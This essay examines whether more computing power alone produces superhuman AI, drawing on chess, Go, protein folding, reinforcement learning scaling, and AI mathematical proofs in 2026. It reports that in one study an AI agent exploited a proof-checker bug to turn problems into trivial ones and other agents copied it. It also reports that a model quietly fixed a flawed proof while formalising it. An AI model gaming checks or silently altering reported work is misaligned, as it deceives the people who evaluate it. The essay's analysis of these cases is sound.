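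Extra attempts helped much less when no verifier was available to pick out the correct answers. On MATH, a set of mathematical word problems, a small Llama 3 model produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems with 100 attempts and 98.44% with 10,000, judged against the answer key. Without the key, Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer, the answer that a second network scored highest, and the winner of a vote weighted by those scores. The largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly. Voting fails here because a correct answer that turns up once in a hundred attempts will rarely be the most common one.

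The scoring network's failures were more avoidable. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's correct solutions to a set of easier problems and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, so a better scoring network would usually have had sound reasoning to detect.

More attempts did not help models that had no initial chance of success. Eight Pythia models, with up to 12 billion weights, solved none of the competitive-programming problems even with 10,000 attempts at each, possibly because their training data included less code. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

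Since then, developers have used much of their additional compute to improve each attempt, through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and longer reasoning before the model answers. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these later stages of training have begun to use at least as much compute as pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. They also judge that longer reasoning can improve today's models only to a limited extent, and that the gains level off fairly quickly.

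### Five domains

| Domain | What checks an attempt | Time for an attempt and its check | Initial chance of success | Room above people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The rules, exactly | Seconds | High against an equal opponent | Large |
| Theorem proving | A proof checker, almost exactly | Seconds to minutes | Anything from high to nil | Large |
| Programming | Tests, incompletely | Seconds to hours | Often fair | Probably large |
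| Essay writing | Readers, who disagree | Seconds to write, minutes to read | High for a passable essay | Unclear |
| Drug trials | Patients' health, with careful statistics | Years | Low | Large |

Chess meets every requirement. Theorem proving comes close, if someone writes the theorem in a formal language such as Lean, whose checker tests every step. Even there, a strong search can exploit errors in the checker. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it rewrite a problem into a trivial one, and others adopted the trick, although several agents protested and tried to alert the organisers. The arithmetic above used a constant error rate for the checker, but in practice the rate may rise as the search gets stronger, because a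 stronger search is more likely to find invalid proofs that the checker accepts.

Tests for computer programs are less thorough than proof checkers because they run a program on only some inputs and can miss faults that appear on others. They can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave different results when run twice on the same repair. Of the 122 competition problems they could examine, 35 came with supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. More compute still helps in programming, but part of the improvement will be in passing tests rather than in writing good software.

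A system can write an essay far more easily than anyone can run a drug trial, but the quality of the essay is harder to check. Brown and colleagues single out creative writing as a task in which comparisons between attempts are more subjective. A developer can train a network to predict readers' ratings, then train the writing model to score well on those predictions. But after enough training, essays that score well may no longer please readers. Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the Evaluation Problem, and they think it could stall the progress of AI systems well beyond writing. Success at a narrower aim, such as making people click on a headline, is easy to measure reliably, and more compute could well make a system superhuman at that without making its essays any better.

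In drug development, the delay comes from the time the body takes to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that a trial takes five years and one candidate drug in ten works. Finding one that works by testing candidates one after another then takes 50 years on average. A system whose candidates worked half the time would cut this to ten years, but no amount of compute would cut it below the five years of a single trial. Companies can run trials in parallel, though each needs its own patients and money. A good enough simulation would remove the delay, but Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate novel organisms precisely over long periods.

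A slow physical process does not necessarily rule a domain out. Checking a one-day weather forecast takes a day, but a forecasting system can train on decades of weather records in a few hours. Medicine has fewer records to train on, and none for a drug that nobody has taken.

### Problems that grow exponentially

Some problems remain too hard for fast machines even with a perfect verifier. Suppose a school timetable depends on 60 yes-or-no decisions and must satisfy many constraints. Checking one timetable is quick, but there are 2^60 possible timetables, or about a billion billion. A machine that checked a billion a second would need 37 years to try them all, and a machine a thousand times faster would need 13 days. If the school added ten more decisions, the faster machine would also need 37 years. In general, a machine s times faster can try every combination of only log₂ s more decisions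 in the same time, so a millionfold increase in speed adds about 20.

Timetabling is an NP-hard problem, one of a large class for which nobody has found a method that is fast in every case. Genewein and colleagues mention NP-hard problems as a type where adding compute alone is ineffective. A proposed timetable takes little compute to check, but p in the formula for repeated attempts is tiny, because a random guess succeeds about once in 2^60 attempts if only one timetable works.

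Many computer scientists believe, without proof, that exponential growth in running time is unavoidable in the worst cases. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a precise form of this belief, and Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it that AI systems recently produced. If one of them is correct, larger problems could become solvable through a better algorithm rather than faster hardware.

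Hardness of this kind is a weaker barrier to superhuman performance than it looks, because people face the same exponential growth with slower brains. Genewein and colleagues point out that even a superintelligence couldn't play provably perfect chess, but that this may hardly matter, because very strong play takes far less computation. School timetables have approximate solutions too, and a timetable that breaks one minor rule is still useful.

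The barrier is more serious where only an exact answer counts. Breaking a well-designed cipher with a 128-bit key meets most of the requirements, since a machine can test a key instantly and people are very bad at the task. But a nearly correct key is useless, and a machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Genewein and colleagues add that researchers can rarely tell from theory in advance which hard problems have good approximations. For many problems, the only way to find out may be to search for a good approximation.

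### Where reinforcement learning levels off

Repeated attempts don't change p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, whereas reinforcement learning is meant to raise it. In measurements so far, the gains are steady at first, then slow down and nearly stop.

The largest public study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU being the type of chip on which developers train most models. In most of the experiments, a language model with 8 billion weights practised on a fixed set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve as the compute C grew:

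R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers' best training recipe, ScaleRL, had a B of about 2 in one set of runs. With that value, the model makes 80% of the possible gain at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

For ScaleRL on the small model, the pass rate had a ceiling of 0.61. A pass rate can't exceed 1, so the curve had to flatten eventually, but it did so with 39% of attempts still failing.

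Khatri and colleagues found that the ceiling depends on the training recipe. In an early version of the recipe, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer reasoning, larger batches of problems and a larger model also raised it. The larger model overtook the small one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Some recipes that looked better at small compute budgets ended up worse at large ones. In 2025, running a single recipe for longer would have led to a plateau, but changing the recipe or enlarging the model could have kept performance improving for a while.

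Part of the plateau may come from the problems. The model learns by comparing its attempts at the same problem, usually 16 of them, and if all 16 fail or all succeed, it learns nothing. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, all 16 fail 98% of the time. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling by leaving problems with all-fail or all-succeed results out of the calculation, and raised it again by retiring problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. A domain therefore has to keep supplying problems that are neither hopeless nor easy. Self-play does this automatically because the opponent improves along with the player, but a fixed set of mathematics problems runs out of useful ones.

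In a successor paper, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. The predictions held up well in mathematics and less well in programming and planning.

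According to Cheng and colleagues, the plateau usually appears late, at more compute than most training runs use. They mention that Meta saw straight-line gains when it trained its model Muse Spark. Those gains are compatible with a plateau further out, since the middle of an S-curve looks straight. Tests of both formulas have so far extended the compute by a factor of only two or three, so they provide little evidence about what happens at a hundred times the compute.

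Cheng and colleagues also asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more likely to use those it has. They had models attempt each problem 1,024 times before and after training. Most often, especially in mathematics, the trained model did better with one attempt and worse with 1,024, having become more dependable but less varied. On BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, one trained model improved from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

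They found that training had reduced the average number of different strategies in the solutions to each problem from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same problem. These strategies may not have been new, since one that the original model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of being missing from 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can alone produce gains and losses of this kind. But their proof assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it can't settle whether longer training would add new ones.

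## Has superhuman performance needed new architectures?

A faster computer and a better program both make a system stronger, and most systems in this debate have had both. Researchers separate the two effects by keeping either the computer or the program fixed and varying the other. Chess suits this method because many old programs still run, and Elo ratings put old and new programs on one scale.

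### Old chess programs on new machines, and the reverse

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a pair of experiments, described in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. The first measures how little computation a modern engine needs to beat an old engine running on the hardware of its own day. The second measures how much computation the old engine needs to keep up with the modern engine running on modern hardware. The results may differ widely because programmers write for the machines they have. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the modern engine wins with 1% of the old hardware, so better software is worth a factor of 100. But the old engine needs 10,000 times the modern hardware to keep up, which puts the factor at 10,000.

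In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke had already run something close to the first experiment. He limited how many positions Stockfish 8 (2016) could search, then worked out which old computers could have searched that many. It would have reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 on a 486, a desktop processor from 1994, three years before IBM beat him with a supercomputer. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke repeated the work using measured Stockfish speeds instead of general processor ratings, which moved the date to 1997. The PC chess programs of the time didn't reach that level until about 2006, so the better software was equivalent to nine or ten years of hardware progress.

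Extra speed again brought diminishing returns. Searching sixteen times as many positions per move raised Stockfish 8's rating from 1903 to 2802 at the bottom of the range, but added only 97 points at the top.

Stockfish 8 had no neural network. Like Deep Blue, it combined alpha-beta search with a hand-written evaluation function. Chess programmers had spent two decades improving both parts without changing the overall structure. They needed better software, but not a new architecture, to put superhuman play on a cheap computer.

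*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes the reverse experiment. Hippke ran Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so he couldn't tell how far behind it was. He then tried a smaller gap, between Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Over those eight years, the speed of a good home processor rose about eightfold, or three doublings. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the computation to match Stockfish 13, so software had contributed the equivalent of five doublings.

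Eight times the computation closed 189 Elo points of the gap between the two versions. That gap is 379 points on a rating list of many engines, but 631 in games between versions of Stockfish, and such games tend to exaggerate differences. Hippke concluded that computing power explains 30% to 50% of the progress and better algorithms explain the rest. All his games lasted about 30 seconds or less, and he only assumed that longer ones would give the same result. Stockfish had also added a small neural network by version 13, so a change of architecture may account for some of the progress he credited to algorithms, though his test can't measure how much.

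The contrast is sharper in Go. A commenter on Christiano's post points to KataGo, which learned through self-play, as AlphaZero did. On a single processor core, with only one step of search per move, it plays at the level of a strong amateur. According to the commenter, older Go programs can't reach that level even on large computing clusters. He adds that neural networks became practical only because hardware had improved, so this gain is also partly due to hardware.

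### Computing power in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) estimate a much larger share for computing power in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. For five fields, they collected the performance of past systems and the compute each one used, then fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of compute. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

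| Field | Data points | Change with ten times the compute | Share explained by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 more Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 more Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | 22 | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | 33 | Success rate up by 43 percentage points, after removing the trend over time | 85% |
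| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 more points on a scale of 100 | 87% |

For chess, 88% is hard to square with Hippke's 30% to 50%. The periods differ, but I suspect the method matters more.

Thompson and colleagues' chess data cover different programs, from Alex Bernstein's in 1957 to Komodo in 2019. The faster machines generally ran better programs, so the estimated effect of computing power includes gains from better software. They partly concede this when they attribute progress to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

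They defend the causal claim by citing engineers' own tests. A weather service, for instance, can give a forecast twice the usual computing time and see whether it improves. Such a test shows that extra compute helps, but not how much of sixty years' progress compute alone would have brought.

The protein-folding figure is the weakest of the five. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers but could extract the compute for only five models, including AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2. That is too few to separate the effect of AlphaFold 2's extra compute from the effect of its new design.

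### Effective compute in language models

Effective compute multiplies physical compute by the gains from better algorithms, so calculating it requires an estimate of those gains.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from published results that the gains for language models from 2012 to 2023 came to a factor of about 22,000, or 2.8 a year. They attributed only about 20% of this, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer. A 2025 estimate by Ho and others, which Genewein and colleagues cite, is about six times a year for modern models.

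In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency from better algorithms. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

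They found most of the missing gain by training transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text one word at a time) at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a lenient error target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one.

The scaling law explains how an advantage can grow like this. If error ≈ a × C^(−b) for both architectures but the new one has a larger b, its advantage f grows with the compute C that the old one would need:

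f ∝ C^(1 − b_old/b_new).

If b_new is 25% larger than b_old, for example, the exponent is 0.2, and the advantage quadruples with each thousandfold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to the compute of 2023 and estimated that the switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, the discovery that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text, contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything else the researchers tested contributed a factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,360, and the transformer makes up 72% of it on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 6.5 between that product and the 22,000 might come from better data or from many small improvements that they didn't test.

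The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation from an experiment whose largest transformer had 29 million weights, and a slightly different slope for the LSTMs would change it considerably. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But if the figure is even roughly right, one new architecture would account for most of the algorithmic gains, which undermines the view of Genewein and colleagues that those gains come largely from many small changes.

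It would also mean that some of what researchers record as algorithmic progress is really the effect of more compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each word. These models stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, but their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year as they get larger, even without any new inventions.

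This makes the usual sum for effective compute less reliable, because it treats hardware and algorithms as independent factors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts the usual model, in which capability is the algorithms' quality A times the training compute T, with an extreme alternative. A formula that fits its description is

capability = T × min(A, T).

Better algorithms then raise capability only until A reaches T, after which developers need more compute to benefit from them. The paper also raises the possibility that researchers found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up. In that case, a shortage of compute might have led them to different methods that were also good.

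Within the transformer era, compute has accounted for most of the performance of the best language models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. It attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The compute behind the top model rose by a factor of nearly 5,000, while improvements shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Methods mattered more at lower performance levels. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell by a factor of 50.

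This is again a regression on historical data, so it has the weakness already noted for chess. Also, the top model at the end of the period was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had not trained to reason at length before answering.

### AlphaFold 2 and a chess transformer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists data as a third input alongside compute and algorithms, and two well-known systems show why data matters here.

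In the 2020 round of CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92 out of 100. DeepMind had designed the network for this one problem. Its inputs are the protein's amino acid sequence and similar sequences from other species, since two positions that tend to mutate together are probably close in the folded protein. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions and updates the entries in threes, because the distances between three points must be able to form a triangle. A final module places each amino acid in space by moving and rotating it.

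The network uses attention, the transformer's mechanism for letting each part of an input draw on every other part, but a standard transformer has none of this geometry built in. The computing power was not extraordinary either. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips, whereas AlphaZero's self-play used 5,000 chips. The scarcer resource was the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists had been filling since 1971. It held roughly 170,000 structures, many of which had taken months or years of laboratory work.

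AlphaFold 2 fits Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that a system gains most when it concentrates its capacity on a narrow task. It's less clear that the built-in geometry was necessary. DeepMind removed some of it from AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without losing accuracy, as Sutton would have predicted. But AlphaFold 3 came later and kept much of the earlier design, so it can't show that a general-purpose network would have solved the problem in 2020.

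The other system is a standard transformer with 270 million weights, which Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained in 2024 to play chess without search. They had Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second on each legal move in positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess, which produced about 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning. The transformer learned to predict these estimates. To play, it rates every legal move and picks the one it rates highest.

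Against people on Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2895 in blitz, a fast form of chess. That is grandmaster strength, though Lichess ratings aren't on FIDE's scale, and the program was still much weaker than Stockfish. It also had trouble finishing won games, because when many moves win, it could switch between them without making progress. In these cases, the researchers let Stockfish help choose the move.

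The program does without search only while it plays. It was trained on fifteen billion estimates from Stockfish, which at a twentieth of a second each come to about 24 years of computing on one processor. The experiment shows that a general-purpose architecture can store a great deal of chess skill, but not that it could have found that skill without Stockfish, which was already superhuman. Biologists had no such program for proteins, so the data for AlphaFold 2 had to come from laboratories.

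### Do reasoning models count as new?

Reasoning models are transformers trained through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues quote an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that switching to such models was equivalent to using up to ten times the pretraining compute, though it required much more inference compute.

The structure of the network stays the same, so by the usual definition reasoning models are not a new architecture.

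A reasonable objection is that writing out its working changes the calculation a transformer performs, even if the network stays the same. A transformer passes each word through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of calculation it can do in sequence before it produces the next word. When it writes 10,000 words of working, it makes 10,000 passes, and each can use what the earlier ones wrote. The calculation as a whole is much longer and resembles a program with a notepad more than a single pass through a network.

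Earlier language models could already work step by step, and users found that asking them to do so often improved their answers. Reinforcement learning made the models much better at using this ability, which the transformer already had. AlphaGo Zero's designers also combined mostly familiar parts and changed what the network learned from, so in both cases the important invention was a way of training.

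### The answer under each reading

On the strict reading, only the amount of computation may change. Stockfish 8 meets this condition, since the same program goes from amateur to superhuman strength as it searches more positions. But Stockfish 8 dates from 2016, and once someone has written the right program, it's easy to show that more computation makes it superhuman. The claim is more interesting for programs that existed before machines reached that level. Of these, Deep Blue comes closest to meeting the condition, but its designers added chess knowledge as well as speed.

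The loose reading allows new data, training methods and refinements, as long as the system stays in the same family. Chess fits this reading because alpha-beta search with a hand-written evaluation was enough for superhuman play. Go does not, because programs needed neural networks to judge positions, and neither does protein folding, at least historically. Language models have fit it since 2017, in the sense that developers have kept the transformer while performance rose, but the transformer itself was the kind of change that would be unnecessary if the claim were true.

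Whether the same family of architectures can reach general intelligence is a separate question. Genewein and colleagues describe today's recipe as pretraining a large transformer on human data, refining it in several stages, and then freezing its weights, with long reasoning, retrieval and tools added when it runs. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that this recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI. The missing ingredients they name include a nearly unlimited working memory, the ability to keep learning after training, and reliable decision-making in interactive environments.

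They distinguish "evolutions" of the present recipe, some of which they consider necessary, from "paradigm shifts" such as completely new architectures, which they consider almost impossible to predict. Their category of evolutions is broad enough to include Mamba and S4, sequence models that replace the transformer's attention because the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. Someone could therefore believe that the current paradigm will suffice and still expect the transformer to disappear.

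Their verdict also applies only to general systems. A machine that must do any job a person might do probably has to keep learning after training, but a chess program can play every game with the same weights and no memory of the previous one, because the rules and the goal stay the same.

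## Do the mathematical results of 2026 bear the claim out?

Mathematics is the best current test of whether computing power is enough. It meets the conditions that made chess suitable nearly as well as chess does. Its open problems also set a high standard, because no human has solved them, sometimes despite decades of trying. In 2026 AI systems began to solve such problems, at first a few at a time and then by the hundred.

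### From school sums to open problems

About five years earlier, OpenAI had tested a model on grade-school word problems. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that the model scored 55%, while children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. In the summer of 2025, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold* reports that this model wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had called olympiad problems too difficult for AI to solve in real time.

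Two of the model's developers told Scientific American that they trained it with reinforcement learning and, towards the end, let it think for hours instead of minutes, which brought "surprising gains".

The next test was FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers that the research organisation Epoch AI launched in 2025. (OpenAI had helped to pay for FrontierMath, a fact that became public only after the company reported a record score on it.) By September 2026 the best models had saturated Tier 4, meaning that their scores no longer showed which was better, and OpenAI was already testing its models on unsolved problems.

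In May 2026 one of OpenAI's models disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. On 1 August the company published ten more results from an early version of its model Astra. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows AI closely, noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result, but that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

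Later that month, Anthropic reported a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points of a function, called its nontrivial zeros, all lie on one line. The best previous proof showed that about 42% of them do, and Anthropic's model Claude raised this to more than 66%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that a staff member with no mathematical training asked for a serious attempt at the hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to the model. Claude wrote about 31 million tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). Human mathematicians then condensed the argument, and someone later proved the same bounds independently by a different method.

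### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September OpenAI announced a far more famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For an incompressible fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, asks whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. The alternative is a singularity, where the speed grows without bound in a finite time.

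The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that smooth flows stay smooth when no outside force acts, in infinite space and in a space that repeats periodically. Statements C and D say that in those two settings some smooth starting flow breaks down under some smooth force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D. Genewein and colleagues are therefore right to call this the forced problem. The unforced problem, which most people mean by "the Navier–Stokes problem", remains open.

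Allowing a force makes the problem easier but not trivial. Any velocity field satisfies the first equation for some force, because one can calculate f from the other terms. So a mathematician can pick a vortex that speeds up to infinity and work out what force would produce it. Normally that force becomes infinite too, which the problem doesn't allow. In the vortex that OpenAI's proof constructs, the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all grow without bound but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. The vortex also shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps its energy finite. Kinetic energy grows with the square of the speed, so each time the speed doubles, the volume of the fast region must fall to about a quarter.

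OpenAI used about 10,000 copies of a model as agents, which could run code, read a stored version of the internet and message one another. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them had worked the whole time, that would equal a century of continuous work by one agent. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, about 4,200 times as many as Claude used in August.

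NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost at $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices. OpenAI's executives said only "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outsider's guess that the company's own computing cost was closer to $1 million.

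People also steered the work. They gave the four statements to separate groups of agents and included some easier problems. On one of these, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, with no outside force acting on the fluid. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. The human contribution may have been small compared with the mathematics, but the experiment relied on more than added computing power.

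### What a proof checker checks

After the agents finished, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the result into the formal language Lean and checking it. A Lean file contains the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. A file can still compile if its author has marked a gap with the word "sorry" or assumed an extra axiom. If it contains neither and compiles, the theorem follows from the standard axioms, barring a bug in Lean itself.

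This makes Lean a very good verifier. A reader needs to study only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, no matter how long the proof is or whether its author is reliable.

Those do need careful reading, because Lean cannot check whether they express what mathematicians meant. Statement C, for instance, is that no smooth solution exists for a certain force. If the Lean definition of a solution accidentally contained contradictory conditions, no solution could exist and the theorem would be trivially true. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026), an independent paper, describes OpenAI's files as covering forced breakdown in both infinite and periodic space. That agrees with statements C and D, but the paper mentions the files only in passing and does not audit them.

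A valid Lean proof also does not guarantee that the accompanying English proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to turn this proof into Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof of the theorem.

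Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One bound in the Navier–Stokes paper covers a certain number of derivatives of a function. To prove it, the English argument uses four more derivatives than that of another function, while the Lean code uses five more. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound from the one in the English proof, by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the English proof is wrong, but they argue that it still needs ordinary peer review.

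They also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text. An AI system might still be able to translate most actual papers faithfully.

Lean played a limited part in finding the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI says the agents reached their solution before the Lean translation began, so they must have evaluated most of their attempts without a complete formal check, and the model was apparently accurate enough at this to find the proof.

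### 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave the same internal model about 4,000 problems and on 6 October released 722 manuscripts, organised into 372 groups of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American nearly every paper came from a single agent responding to a single prompt.

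The three-hour figure is for successes only. If each group answered one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the 4,000. If it also spent three hours on each failure, it spent about 32 hours per success. These estimates are rough because a group can contain several results and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Even 32 hours is very little for a problem that specialists have failed to solve for years.

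One claimed result is a faster way to multiply square matrices (tables of numbers). The work needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and the release lowers the best known value of ω from about 2.37 to 2.25. For matrices with a million rows, this makes n^ω about five times smaller, but the actual saving also depends on constant factors that the formula leaves out. According to a summary quoted in the blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), nobody has found a practical case where the method is faster.

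Another manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all have real part ½. Mathematicians had already excluded zeros from a region near real part 1, but that region narrows further up the plane. The new proof excludes every zero with a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who did this would immediately win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, this manuscript was one of the exceptions to the standard procedure, and people edited the write-up.

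The release also includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate the answers to many hard problems. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

### How far outsiders have checked the results

Mathematicians mostly believe the Navier–Stokes theorem. The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Lean code compiled as expected and that the community seemed to agree the proof was correct. Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote later that month that independent review was still incomplete, including the check of whether the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim. In their first two papers on the construction,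 other researchers took it as given without checking it.

The evidence for the October release is weaker. Only 127 of the solved problems came with Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), or about a third if measured against the 372 groups. OpenAI warns that the other proofs may contain errors. The independent group of mathematicians it consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

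By late October OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. Thezvi takes the small number as a sign that the model checks its work well, since many mathematicians would love to catch it in an error. This inference is reasonable for the famous results, which attract the most readers, but weaker for the rest, because many of the papers run to more than 100 pages and specialists had only had about three weeks to read them.

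On 26 October OpenAI announced three further results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the worst cases of hard problems. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper but still refutes the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who first proposed the hypothesis, were organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, and the review was still under way at the end of October. Chip.pl's *30-letnia hipoteza do kosza* (2026) mentions that Anthropic has also announced a result against the hypothesis.

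The third result is in quantum field theory. The outside experts chose to write their own account of it before anyone published the AI's material, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, so nobody outside that process could yet judge the result.

### Whose ideas were they?

If the decisive ideas came from people, the results are weaker evidence of what computing power can do, which is why the dispute over Navier–Stokes matters here. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year on related problems with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's. The day before OpenAI's announcement, they published a proof that a smooth force can produce a singularity in the Euler equations.

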